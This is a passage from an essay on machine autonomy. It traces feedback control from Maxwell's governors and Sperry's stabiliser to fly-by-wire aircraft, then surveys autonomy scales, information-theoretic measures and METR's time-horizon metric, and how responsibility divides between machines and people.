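A worse fault was that governors sometimes shook. Maxwell's example was a governor that Fleeming Jenkin had built. The two men were measuring the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and according to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, they needed the device to control the spinning of a coil. Adjusting the governor could make it correct the speed faster, but past a certain point it broke into what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk.

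The cause was much the same as in the Flyer. The governor's moving part had inertia, so it went on moving after the speed was right and overcorrected. After a disturbance, Maxwell wrote, the error may grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing to and fro more and more widely, or swing less and less. A good governor allows only errors that shrink. For Jenkin's design, he worked out that this happens when

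(*F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*) × *Y*/*B* > *G*/*B*

*M* is the inertia of the machine and *B* that of the governor's moving part. *F* is how strongly the governor responds to an error in speed, *G* is how much harder the brake grips for each unit the part moves, and *Y* is the friction that slows the part down.

If *F*/*M* and *Y*/*B* both equal 1, the left-hand side is 2, so the governor settles if *G*/*B* is below 2 and keeps oscillating if it is above. A builder who wants a stronger brake must therefore add friction. Doubling *Y*/*B* raises the limit from 2 to 6. Maxwell advised adding friction by hanging a weight from the moving part in a thick liquid.

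He remarked that inventors did not usually notice these motions, because they naturally attended to how a machine "is designed to act". When he combined two governors in one machine, he found two conditions it had to meet to settle, but could not show that meeting them was enough. He added that somebody had already built and used the combined governor.

Governors, like the Wright Flyer, worked before anyone fully understood them. A governor that oscillated was less able to run an engine unattended, and it became more able once Maxwell's analysis showed builders how to damp the oscillation.

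### Sperry's stabiliser

On 18 June 1914, at an aeroplane safety competition on the Seine near Paris, a young American, Lawrence Sperry, flew past the judges with both hands in the air. On the second pass, according to the history website HistoryNet, his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed about 7 feet out along a wing. The aircraft tipped under his weight and then righted itself. On the third pass both men stood on the wings and waved, leaving the pilot's seat empty. Sperry won the first prize of 50,000 francs.

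A month later, his father, the inventor Elmer Sperry, filed a patent application, *Aeroplane-stabilizer*, that explained how such a device works. A heavy, fast-spinning wheel resists any change in the direction of its axis. Sperry mounted four of these wheels, or gyroscopes, on a pivoted platform, which stayed level while the aeroplane tilted around it. The device thus measured the angle between the platform and the aeroplane's frame. It could not determine from this angle where the aeroplane was or where it was going.

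When the frame tilted, it closed an electrical contact or opened a valve. A separate power source moved the control surfaces, so the gyroscopes did no heavy work. In one version, a small windmill kept a set of gears turning, and an electromagnet connected them to the cables when a correction was needed. In another, compressed air drove a piston. As the surface moved, a cord pulled the contact after it until the circuit broke, so a small tilt produced a small correction. Sperry also added a vane that turned when a gust struck it and started the correction almost at once. A pilot of the Flyer had to anticipate errors in much the same way.

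The device held the aeroplane level unless the pilot moved a hand lever, which shifted the set-point and made the aeroplane climb or descend with the stabiliser still working. Sperry wrote that the aviator need not surrender entire control but could keep the aeroplane "under supervision". His later design, *Automatic Pilot for Aeroplanes* (1922), made this easier. The pilot pulled the handle until the nose had risen far enough and then let go, and the gyroscope held the new angle. A switch on the handle cut the gyroscope out altogether.

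The 1914 design overrode the pilot's choice of set-point in one case. If the aeroplane slowed down so much that it might stall, a wind gauge triggered magnets that disconnected the stabiliser's hand lever and put the aeroplane into a glide. The device could therefore act against the pilot's last instruction, but other people, not the machine, had made that choice beforehand. Elmer Sperry had decided that a slow aeroplane should glide, and whoever installed the gauge set the speed at which this happened.

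Pilots still had to judge when to trust the device. Lieutenant Patrick Bellinger, whom the US Navy had assigned to the trials, tended to grab the controls whenever the gyroscopes seemed slow. According to HistoryNet, he once held back too long and the aircraft flew into the water at full speed, though both men escaped with only a soaking. Bellinger could have intervened, and he knew the device was experimental, but he had only moments to tell whether it was correcting slowly or not at all.

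The platform itself could also tilt. Sperry warned that this was especially troublesome during a long spiral descent, and he added a motor to push the platform back. Feedback removes only the error that a device measures, so if the platform leaned by 10 degrees, the stabiliser would hold the aeroplane at the wrong angle, and a pilot who could see the horizon would have to correct it.

### Aircraft that no pilot could steady

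Sperry's stabiliser took over work that a pilot could also do by hand. Computers later made corrections that no person could make fast enough.

In a traditional aircraft, cables and rods connect the pilot's stick to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which works out how to move the surfaces and signals the motors that move them. The computer can also measure the aircraft's motion and correct it without waiting for the pilot. NASA's *Fly-by-Wire Systems Enable Safer, More Efficient Flight* (2011) describes the agency's first attempt to do this with a digital computer. NASA's engineers believed that no digital computer was fit to fly an aeroplane, until Neil Armstrong objected that one had just guided him to the Moon and back. They put a spare Apollo guidance computer into an F-8 Crusader, a naval fighter, and Gary Krier flew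 it on 25 May 1972.

Krier's stick had no mechanical connection to the control surfaces. If the digital computer failed, he would have had to rely on three simpler analogue ones, though no pilot ever needed them during the programme. The engineers then spent years building a system of three digital computers that could keep the aircraft flying after a fault. Tomayko reports in *Computers Take Flight* that it tolerated real faults without any loss of performance.

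This reliability gave designers a reason to reopen the old dispute between chauffeurs and airmen. Stability makes an aircraft less agile and can add drag. If a computer made the corrections, designers could give up inherent stability to make a fighter more agile. The designers of the F-16, the first production aircraft with fly-by-wire, did this.

The experimental X-29 first flew in 1984. HistoryNet's *Can you identify this forward-swept-wing X-plane?* explains that its centre of gravity was so far back that not even a test pilot could have compensated. Christian Gelzer, a NASA historian quoted in *Grumman X-29*, called it "unflyable — literally" without its computer, which corrected the flight path 40 times a second.

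The Flyer's pilot took roughly 0.2 seconds to react to an error, and the X-29's computer made eight corrections in that time. An error growing as fast as the Flyer's would increase by about a third during the pilot's delay, but by only 3.5% between computer corrections.

The Wrights made their aircraft unstable in pitch by accident, whereas the X-29's designers did so deliberately and could calculate the consequences. The X-29 was far harder for its pilot to control, but its makers understood it far better. An observer who saw only an unstable nose and a stream of corrections might think the two aircraft were equally out of control.

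Computer-controlled aircraft could still develop the kind of oscillation that Maxwell had studied. In 1977, as the prototype Space Shuttle *Enterprise* was landing, its pilot overcontrolled it and set off a sustained oscillation. NASA engineers reproduced the problem on the F-8 and used the aircraft to test filters that would suppress the motion. The pilot's movements and the computer's response formed a single feedback loop, so it would be difficult to divide the blame for such an oscillation by asking which of them was flying.

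A total computer failure would be easier to judge. The X-29's engineers concluded that the aircraft would break up if all three flight computers failed together. No pilot could prevent this, however skilled, so the pilot would not meet the control condition for blame. The people who approved the aircraft might meet it, because they decided how much backup was enough. NASA estimated that the risk of total failure was the same as the risk of mechanical failure in a conventional system, and they would be at fault if they made that estimate carelessly.

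### Whether a torpedo has a purpose

Unlike the Flyer, a governor or autopilot seems to have a state that it works to reach. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that some machines therefore have purposes of their own. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of a wartime attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but the essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Weber and Suchman (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, trace today's ideas about autonomous machines partly to early cybernetics.

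The 1943 essay defines purpose by an object's outward behaviour and ignores what the object is made of. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone's behaviour is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. The most important kind of purposeful behaviour uses negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next.

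By this standard a clock has no purpose of its own, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun has none either, since its owner can fire it at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target is "intrinsically purposeful". Its present error causes it to turn, and the whole process can be deterministic, so this kind of purpose does not require the future to influence the present, as critics of purpose in science had feared it would.

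The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, replied that the purpose belonged to the people who made or described such a machine. He noted that the essay he was answering never defined "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, so almost any outcome could count as a goal. He thought an observer could pick out one outcome as *the* goal of a lifeless object only by bringing in human purposes without saying so.

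Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, reports Taylor's best-known counterexample, a torpedo tied by its nose to a ship that tows it. If the rope pulls the torpedo back whenever it drifts, and eventually brings it to the hull, the torpedo seems to satisfy the definition. Yet nobody would say it was trying to hit the ship.

Taylor's torpedo does not quite work as a counterexample, because the ship supplies the energy. The 1943 essay would class the torpedo's behaviour as passive, like that of the thrown stone. Taylor could answer by giving the torpedo a motor and letting the rope only steer it, which would make it harder to exclude under the definition. A stable aeroplane such as the S.E.5 is similarly hard to exclude. The force that levels its nose grows with the error, and its engine keeps the process going. That looks like purposeful behaviour by the 1943 standard,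 even though no separate part of the aeroplane measures anything.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They also gave an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked if it makes any important difference to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism is steering.

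Whether a driver or a mechanism is in control makes very little difference to the man on the road, since he should jump out of the way in both cases, but it matters a great deal to a court. The driver wanted to kill him, whereas with a mechanism the court would look for whoever had installed it and chosen the victim. In a later reply, Taylor explained purpose in terms of beliefs and desires, which is closer to what the court would want to know.

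A homing torpedo shows what each side got right. Suppose the torpedo steers towards the sound of a ship's engines. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, whereas a shell would carry on to where the ship used to be. This difference does not depend on how anyone describes the two weapons, so Rosenblueth and colleagues were right to attribute it to the torpedo itself.

If the ship's crew drop a noisemaker into the sea and the torpedo hits that instead, the torpedo has succeeded by its own feedback, because it reached the source of the sound. It has failed only by the standard of the navy that launched it, which wanted to sink a ship. Taylor was right that an observer can learn from the torpedo's behaviour that it homes in on noise, but not that the noise was supposed to come from an enemy.

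If a builder mounts a thermostat directly above a radiator, it will switch off the heating when its sensor reaches 20 degrees, although the rest of the room may be at 15. The feedback is working, but the occupant is still cold. If the occupant turns the dial down to 18, the thermostat will hold its sensor at 18 just as reliably, because nothing in the mechanism resists the change.

### How much independence self-correction brings

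A thermostat holds whatever temperature it is set to, which is the main reason not to confuse self-correction with self-legislation. In Castelfranchi's terms, a steam engine with a governor is independent of its attendant for keeping its speed steady, but not for what that speed should be. The same is true of Sperry's aeroplane and the X-29, and even of aircraft with nobody aboard. During the First World War, Lawrence Sperry worked on an aerial torpedo, a pilotless aircraft meant to fly a preset course to a target. It would have had no human guidance after launch, but people would still have chosen its course and target.

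These machines therefore have operational autonomy for a narrow task. A governor runs without an attendant even when its builder understands it perfectly, so calling it autonomous is not merely a sign of ignorance about how it works. This counts against the comparison argument's conclusion that "autonomous" is never warranted.

Feedback does not excuse the operator, however. It lets a driverless car pursue a goal only in the sense that a toilet cistern pursues a water level, and nobody would excuse a plumber for a flooded bathroom on that ground. Anyone who argues that the car differs in kind from the Flyer needs something more than feedback, such as learning or goals that the machine sets for itself.

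Feedback changes what an operator can fairly be held responsible for. The Flyer's pilot was responsible for each movement of the canard. A pilot using Sperry's stabiliser was responsible for the angle it held, for the decision to switch it on and, where there was time, for taking over when it went wrong. The designer was now largely responsible for how well the device made its corrections. Similarly, a landlord who sets the thermostat to 10 degrees in January is responsible for the cold, but if the thermostat sticks, the manufacturer may be responsible instead.

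## How engineers grade and measure machine autonomy

Sperry's stabiliser took over part of a pilot's work and left the rest to the pilot. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to grade such divisions of work on scales, to show how autonomous a machine is and not only whether it is autonomous. But these scales measure different things, so the same machine can score near the top of one and zero on another.

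### Ten levels of deciding

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known scale in 1978, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were studying underwater vehicles that people operated from a distance. Sound travels slowly through water and carries little information, so an operator on a ship could not guide every movement and had to leave some decisions to the vehicle's computer. The scale grades a decision by how much of it the computer makes. In a shorter wording that Sheridan used later, the levels are roughly these:

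1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
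9. It acts and informs the person only if its program selects that.
10. It decides everything and takes no account of the person.

The default changes between levels 5 and 6. If the operator falls asleep at level 5, the machine does nothing, but at level 6 it goes ahead. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. By level 7 the operator has lost control of individual decisions, and above that also starts to lose the knowledge of past behaviour that would help predict what the machine will do next.

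A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, is at different levels on this scale for different decisions. When it changes lanes, it is at level 7 if a screen always shows the passenger what it has done, and at level 8 if the passenger has to ask. For the choice of destination, it is at level 1, or perhaps level 3 if the app lists a few recent addresses. If a fallen tree blocks the road, and the car sends a proposed detour to an employee in a control room and waits for approval, it is at level 5 for that decision.

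In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this difficulty in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and graded each separately. A robotaxi rates high on all four while it drives. A parking sensor that beeps rates high on the first two and lowest on the others, because the driver still has to choose to brake and then do it. If the car hits a bollard, these grades help locate the fault by separating whether the sensor missed the bollard from whether the driver ignored the beep.

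### The driving levels

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines the levels of automation that most car buyers have heard of. The levels are based on which parts of driving a person must still do. At level 0 the person does all of it. At level 1 the car controls either the steering or the speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop, but it drives itself only in conditions its makers have specified, such as one city in reasonable weather. Level 5 removes those limits.

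The SAE level specifies which parts of driving are still the motorist's job, and indicates very little about how well the car drives. A robotaxi is at level 4, and so is a shuttle that circles an airport car park at walking pace with nobody in charge, though the shuttle is much less capable. A level 2 car may cope with far more roads than the shuttle does, but its driver has to keep watch on all of them.

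*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) describes SAE's well-known chart of driving automation levels, which uses one colour where the human is responsible for driving and another where the vehicle is. Calling the vehicle responsible here means only that driving is its task. A car at level 4 can't be blamed or pay compensation, so the chart leaves open which person, if any, takes over the driver's liability.

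Baker and Phillips also notice that the chart never uses the word "autonomy". SAE left it out deliberately, and its standard lists "autonomous" among the terms to avoid, for two reasons. First, the word doesn't show whether a car depends on outside help, such as data sent over a network. SAE would call a car that does "cooperative". Second, SAE says that even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves, since they run on algorithms and follow their users' commands. The first reason is about operational autonomy and the second about self-legislation.

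Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, recommends the term "automated driving" on similar grounds. Engineers fix both the goal and the means of a conveyor belt in advance. According to Rehak, "autonomous" at first meant only that engineers had left the machine some flexibility about the means. That fairly describes a robotaxi. But "automated" is also the usual word for a driverless subway train, which has no such flexibility, so engineers who give up the word "autonomous" need another way to distinguish the taxi from the train.

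### Objections to a single level

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over levels. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) report in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that the task force's members unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems. The task force's main reason was that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers may divide each function differently from one minute to the next, so a vehicle is seldom at one level. The task force also thought that developers had misread Sheridan's scale as a series of steps, each harder to build than the last, when he had meant it as a description.

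The robotaxi with the fallen tree supports the first complaint, since it was at three different levels within one journey. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels do not always have a clear order. One machine might plan a whole route and wait for approval, while another might follow a person's route exactly but never report back. It is hard to say which is more autonomous, because the first makes more of the decisions and the second runs with less supervision.

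Industries also grade different things, so a claim that a machine has "level 4 autonomy" means almost nothing unless the speaker names the scale. Baker and Phillips review more than a dozen scales. Those for robotic surgery grade who decides and who operates, while those for aircraft grade how much of the situation the system can sense and interpret. A NATO advisory group put machines that do not learn at level 3 and machines that do at level 4. The US standards institute NIST defined eleven levels for unmanned vehicles, but several of them are the same in its own chart, which leaves about five distinct levels.

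Baker and Phillips nevertheless propose six levels of autonomy for spacecraft, mainly to help in talking to lawmakers and the public. Even level 0 includes some operational autonomy, because a spacecraft at that level may switch itself to a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 5, the spacecraft develops its own mission parameters and plans, and ground controllers check on it occasionally. That comes closer to choosing a goal than any driving level does, although people still built and launched the spacecraft for a purpose.

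Bradshaw and colleagues prefer to describe machines along two dimensions. *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to perform a task without help, and *self-directedness* is its freedom from outside control. A teenager who can cook for the whole family but isn't allowed to use the stove has the first without the second. The everyday word "autonomy" covers both, and people switch between the two meanings without noticing.

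NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, but a mistake would have been so serious that a large team of engineers controlled them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Bradshaw and colleagues use a household thermostat to show that ability depends on the setting. It can regulate the temperature of a living room without supervision, but the same device would be useless as an outdoor sensor in an Antarctic winter.

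The two dimensions are more useful for assigning responsibility than a single level. The designer largely determines self-sufficiency, while the deployer usually decides how much self-directedness to allow. If a company sends a robotaxi designed for dry streets out into snow, the car's high level of automation is part of the complaint against the company rather than an excuse, because the company removed the human driver who might have compensated. Bradshaw and colleagues make the related point about the rovers that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine, and only they answer for the consequences.

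### Independence measured in bits

To place a machine on any of these scales, someone has to judge who is doing what. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) proposed a numerical measure that a computer could calculate from a record of a machine's behaviour. They called it tentative and said such measures were surprisingly rare for so basic a concept.

The calculation divides the world into a system and its environment, and then asks how well an observer could predict what the system will do next. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. An observer who is waiting for the toss of a fair coin is uncertain by 1 bit, and one who already knows the result is uncertain by 0 bits. The letter *H* stands for this uncertainty. Let *S* be the system's present state, *S′* its next state and *E* the state of the environment. Autonomy is then

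*A* = *H*(*S′* given *E*) − *H*(*S′* given *S* and *E*)

The first term measures how uncertain the system's next state remains once the observer knows the environment. If it is zero, the environment fully determines the next state. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes this term as a measure of non-heteronomy, which here means only that the system's surroundings do not determine what it does. The second term measures how uncertain the next state remains once the observer also knows the system's present state. Subtracting it removes behaviour that is merely random. The difference, written *I*(*S′*; *S* | *E*) in standard notation, measures how much the system's own past helps predict its future beyond what the environment already reveals. The full definition uses the environment's history, not just its latest state.

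Three simple machines show how this works. Each has two states, 0 and 1, and its environment is a fair coin tossed at every step. The copier takes on whatever state the coin shows. The random machine sets its next state by a separate fair toss of its own. The toggle switches state at every step, whatever the coin shows, and the observer does not know which state it started in.

| Machine | Uncertainty once the coin is known | Uncertainty once the machine's state is known too | Autonomy |
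|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random machine | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Toggle | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The copier scores zero because the coin controls it completely. The random machine also scores zero, because neither the coin nor its own past determines what it does. This result is sensible, and it bears on the argument that "autonomous" just means unpredictable, since the random machine is completely unpredictable but has no autonomy by this measure.

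The toggle gets the highest score possible for a two-state machine, though it only alternates between its states. A machine that never changed state would score equally well if the observer did not know which state it was stuck in. In a 2009 report, Bertschinger describes a close relationship between autonomy in this sense and memory, and the toggle's score does come entirely from its one bit of memory. The measure therefore captures independence from an environment but not self-legislation, since a clock can score well without having chosen to keep time.

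The score also depends on what the observer knows. An observer who knew the toggle's starting state and had counted the steps would have no uncertainty, and the score would drop to zero. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, warns that such values are not intrinsic to the machine because they depend on the sampled data and the setting in which someone observes it. She also notes that the second term is always zero for a deterministic machine, so all of its autonomy comes from what the observer cannot work out from the environment alone.

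#### When the machine and its surroundings interact

A bedside lamp with a single push-button is a harder case. Each press switches the lamp on if it was off, or off if it was on. Suppose the owner presses the button at random, half the time. Someone who knows only about the presses can't tell whether the lamp will be on next, but someone who also knows its present state can. The lamp therefore scores 1 bit, the same as the toggle, even though it changes only when its owner presses the button.

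*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives the logical rule behind such a lamp as the standard difficult case. Neither the presses nor the lamp's current state alone predicts its next state, but together they determine it. A second version of the measure, *I*(*S′*; *S*), leaves out the environment and reflects only how well the system's present state predicts its future state, so the lamp scores zero.

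Bertschinger and colleagues intended the second version for systems that fully control their environment. If a machine has shaped its surroundings, a calculation that first attributes to the surroundings everything they predict will understate the machine's contribution. When influence runs both ways, the record alone is not enough to tell which side produced a pattern. The researchers propose a causal version for cases where someone knows how the parts are connected, but concede that joint effects like the lamp's remain a problem. They connect this to the question of how to attribute control, or responsibility for observed effects, where responsibility means what caused what. Even this weaker kind of responsibility cannot always be divided clearly between a machine and its operator.

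A thermostat shows a more basic mismatch between this measure and engineering usage. Once an observer knows the temperature, the past of the simplest kind of thermostat, set to 20 degrees, adds nothing, so it scores zero by the first version, like the copier. Yet it runs for years with nobody attending to it. All the feedback machines that relieved pilots and engine attendants of work did so by responding closely to their surroundings, which this measure counts as dependence. Operational autonomy is independence from *people*, so to measure it with this formula, an engineer would have to put only the operator's commands into *E*.

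Anyone measuring autonomy must choose what to leave outside the system. Krakauer and colleagues show that if an observer moves part of the environment inside the system's boundary, neither version of the score can fall. A robotaxi counted together with its control room must therefore score at least as high as the robotaxi alone. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) criticizes correlation-based measures because they have trouble distinguishing a system from its environment.

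Albantakis also asks whether a machine's internal structure should count. She compared a range of measures on simulated agents that had evolved to navigate a simple space and solved the task with different wiring. Any measure of how an agent's sensors relate to its movements must give the same score to two agents that behave identically. But integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness, is zero for every network in which signals only travel forwards, however well the agent navigates. A similar dispute arose over the homing torpedo, when Taylor rejected the view of Rosenblueth and colleagues that purpose could be defined by behaviour alone.

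### Grading software agents

Software agents built on language models have their own autonomy scales. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role left to its user. At the first level the user is an *operator*, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and the work. At the third the user is a *consultant*, whom the agent asks for expertise or preferences while it takes the lead. At the fourth the user is an *approver*, who steps in only for risky actions or when the agent is stuck. At the fifth the user is an *observer*, who can watch and press an emergency stop.

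A father using an agent to book a family holiday, for example, could be its operator, telling it which flights to look up, or its approver, hearing nothing until it is ready to pay. The same model could work at either level, depending on when the developer makes the program stop and wait. In Bradshaw's terms, these levels form a scale of self-directedness.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures something closer to self-sufficiency. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have models attempt the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. Each model tries each task about eight times, and the analysts fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. One way of writing such a curve is

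*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *β* is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *h* is what METR calls the model's time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. With a *β* of 1 and a horizon of 12 hours, a model would complete about 92% of one-hour tasks but 20% of 48-hour tasks.

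In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early that year. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would reach 48 hours in less than nine months.

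In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A machine's self-sufficiency varies with the kind of task as well as its length.

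Equal multiples on METR's scale can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

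In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the hours in a horizon are the time a person would need to do a task. The paper rejects the description, often used by journalists, of the horizon as how long an AI can work by itself. A model may finish much sooner than a person would. The people in METR's tests also know less about the job than an employee would, so the figures probably overstate how long an expert would take at work. A machine can also run unattended for a long time without being able to do any of the tasks in the set, as a toilet cistern does for years.

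An agent that succeeds on set tasks may still need supervision at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

How much work people leave to agents in practice is a separate question, and the answer depends on what one counts. Suppose AI writes most of a software company's code, but a person still has to steer or contribute to nine out of ten changes. The work would look largely automated if one counted who typed the code, but only 10% automated if one counted the changes that needed no human help. The second count would also treat a one-line instruction and a thorough rewrite alike, so it would show how often people were involved but not how much they did.

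### The people around the machine

All these scales assume that a machine can have more or less autonomy. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, argue that the word does harm. Researchers use "autonomy" as a metaphor for several kinds of computation, but the public hears something like human freedom and infers that the machine has interests of its own and that nobody can control it. Johnson and Verdicchio also describe "sociotechnical blindness", the failure to see the people who design, launch, monitor and maintain a machine. An armed drone may select its own targets, but officers decided to launch it, and its strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one.

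David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, collected examples from the field in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). A pilot and a sensor operator fly the Predator drone from the ground while analysts study its video. Survey vehicles that dive without a cable depend on a ship's crew to launch and recover them, and on scientists to interpret their maps and pick the next site. The Mars rovers relied on teams on Earth to plan their work, and in Mindell's account the scientists on those teams were the explorers, present on Mars through the rovers. He concludes that engineers have rarely replaced people in such places, and have more often moved them elsewhere and changed their jobs.

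Mindell's cases come from war, the deep sea and space, where missions are expensive and a failure can be impossible to repair. People therefore watch these machines closely, and ordinary machines may get less supervision than his examples suggest. A robot vacuum cleaner has no team supervising it, but its owner still decides when to run it and has to pick up the toys first.

Johnson and Verdicchio's charge cannot apply to every use of the word "autonomy", because they define a graded kind of machine autonomy themselves. On their account, an autonomous machine settles its course of action while it runs, without human intervention and in response to conditions around it. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no intervention either, but it isn't autonomous, because its programmer fixed its whole course in advance. A machine has more autonomy the less help it needs and the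 more it can do. They imagine a program that buys shares in the best company available. If two companies tie, a version that breaks the tie by a rule in its code is more autonomous than one that asks its user to choose.

Their garden example shows why anyone who calls a machine autonomous should say in what respect, as Castelfranchi's relational view requires. One watering system runs on a timer, and another measures the moisture in the soil. The timer runs regardless of the soil's condition, so by the measure in bits it resembles the toggle and scores well, while the moisture-sensing system resembles the copier. Johnson and Verdicchio rank the moisture-sensing system higher, because its owner can go away for the summer, whereas the timer's owner has to switch it off after heavy rain and on again in a drought. The two rankings are compatible because the first concerns independence from the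 soil and the second concerns independence from the owner.

A careful description can call a machine autonomous without hiding the people responsible for it. For example, someone who calls a taxi autonomous can add that it drives without a person ready to take over, within one city, on routes that passengers choose. Those details, which a listener would otherwise have to guess, also suggest whom to ask about the boundary and the choice to operate in that city.

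Johnson and Verdicchio also explain unpredictability differently from the comparison argument. The owners of a robot that waters every garden in a neighbourhood, for example, would not know where it is at a given moment, because the point of having it is that they can stop watching. They could not predict what it will do because they have not seen what its sensors have detected. On this account, people's ignorance results from the machine's operational autonomy, whereas the comparison argument treated that ignorance as the meaning of "autonomous".

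They add that such ignorance has limits. A robot vacuum cleaner may take any path across a carpet, but it will not climb the wall, because nobody gave it the parts to do so. They apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter, which learned racial slurs from other users. Its designers had not foreseen the slurs, but the chatbot did not learn new kinds of action, such as using internet banking.

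The chatbot could only write tweets, which was a useful limit. A language-model agent with a web browser and its user's passwords can do nearly anything a person can do at a desk, including internet banking. People still decide which tools the agent gets, and they are responsible for that decision. But they can no longer predict much about what it will do from knowing its tools.

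## Machines that learn: surprise and self-direction

A language-model agent is hard to predict partly because it learned how to use its tools in training, rather than following rules that someone wrote. Neither the Wrights' aeroplane nor Sperry's stabiliser learned anything, so learning is the most obvious candidate for a difference in kind between those machines and today's.

### Where learned behaviour comes from

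Early programmers usually had to know how to do a task before a computer could do it. Burck (1964) explained in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* that a computer "must be told not merely what to do, but how", in rules that covered every detail.

By then there was already an exception. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that learned to play checkers better than the person who wrote it after 8 to 10 hours of play. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features of a position that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it helped or hurt.

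A program of this kind gives a score to each position it could move to. With only two features, the score might be

score = *w₁* × (lead in pieces) + *w₂* × (lead in available moves)

The numbers *w₁* and *w₂* are called weights. Suppose they are 4 and 1. One move would put the program a piece ahead but leave it three available moves behind, which scores 4 − 3 = 1. Another would leave the pieces level and put it two available moves ahead, which scores 2, so the program chooses that. Wiener (1960) explains in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that the machine stops playing from time to time and works out which weights would have best matched the games it won, rather than those it lost or drew. If this review raises *w₁* to 6, the first move scores 3 and the program now chooses it, although nobody has rewritten an instruction.

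A language model has many billions of weights, and nobody gives it a list of features. Its designers show it a piece of text, have it predict the next word and measure the error, *L*. For each weight they calculate whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and then they adjust it:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × d*L*/d*w*

Here d*L*/d*w* is how fast the error grows as the weight increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. A computer repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning. The designers choose the text, the rewards and *η*, but training determines the weights.

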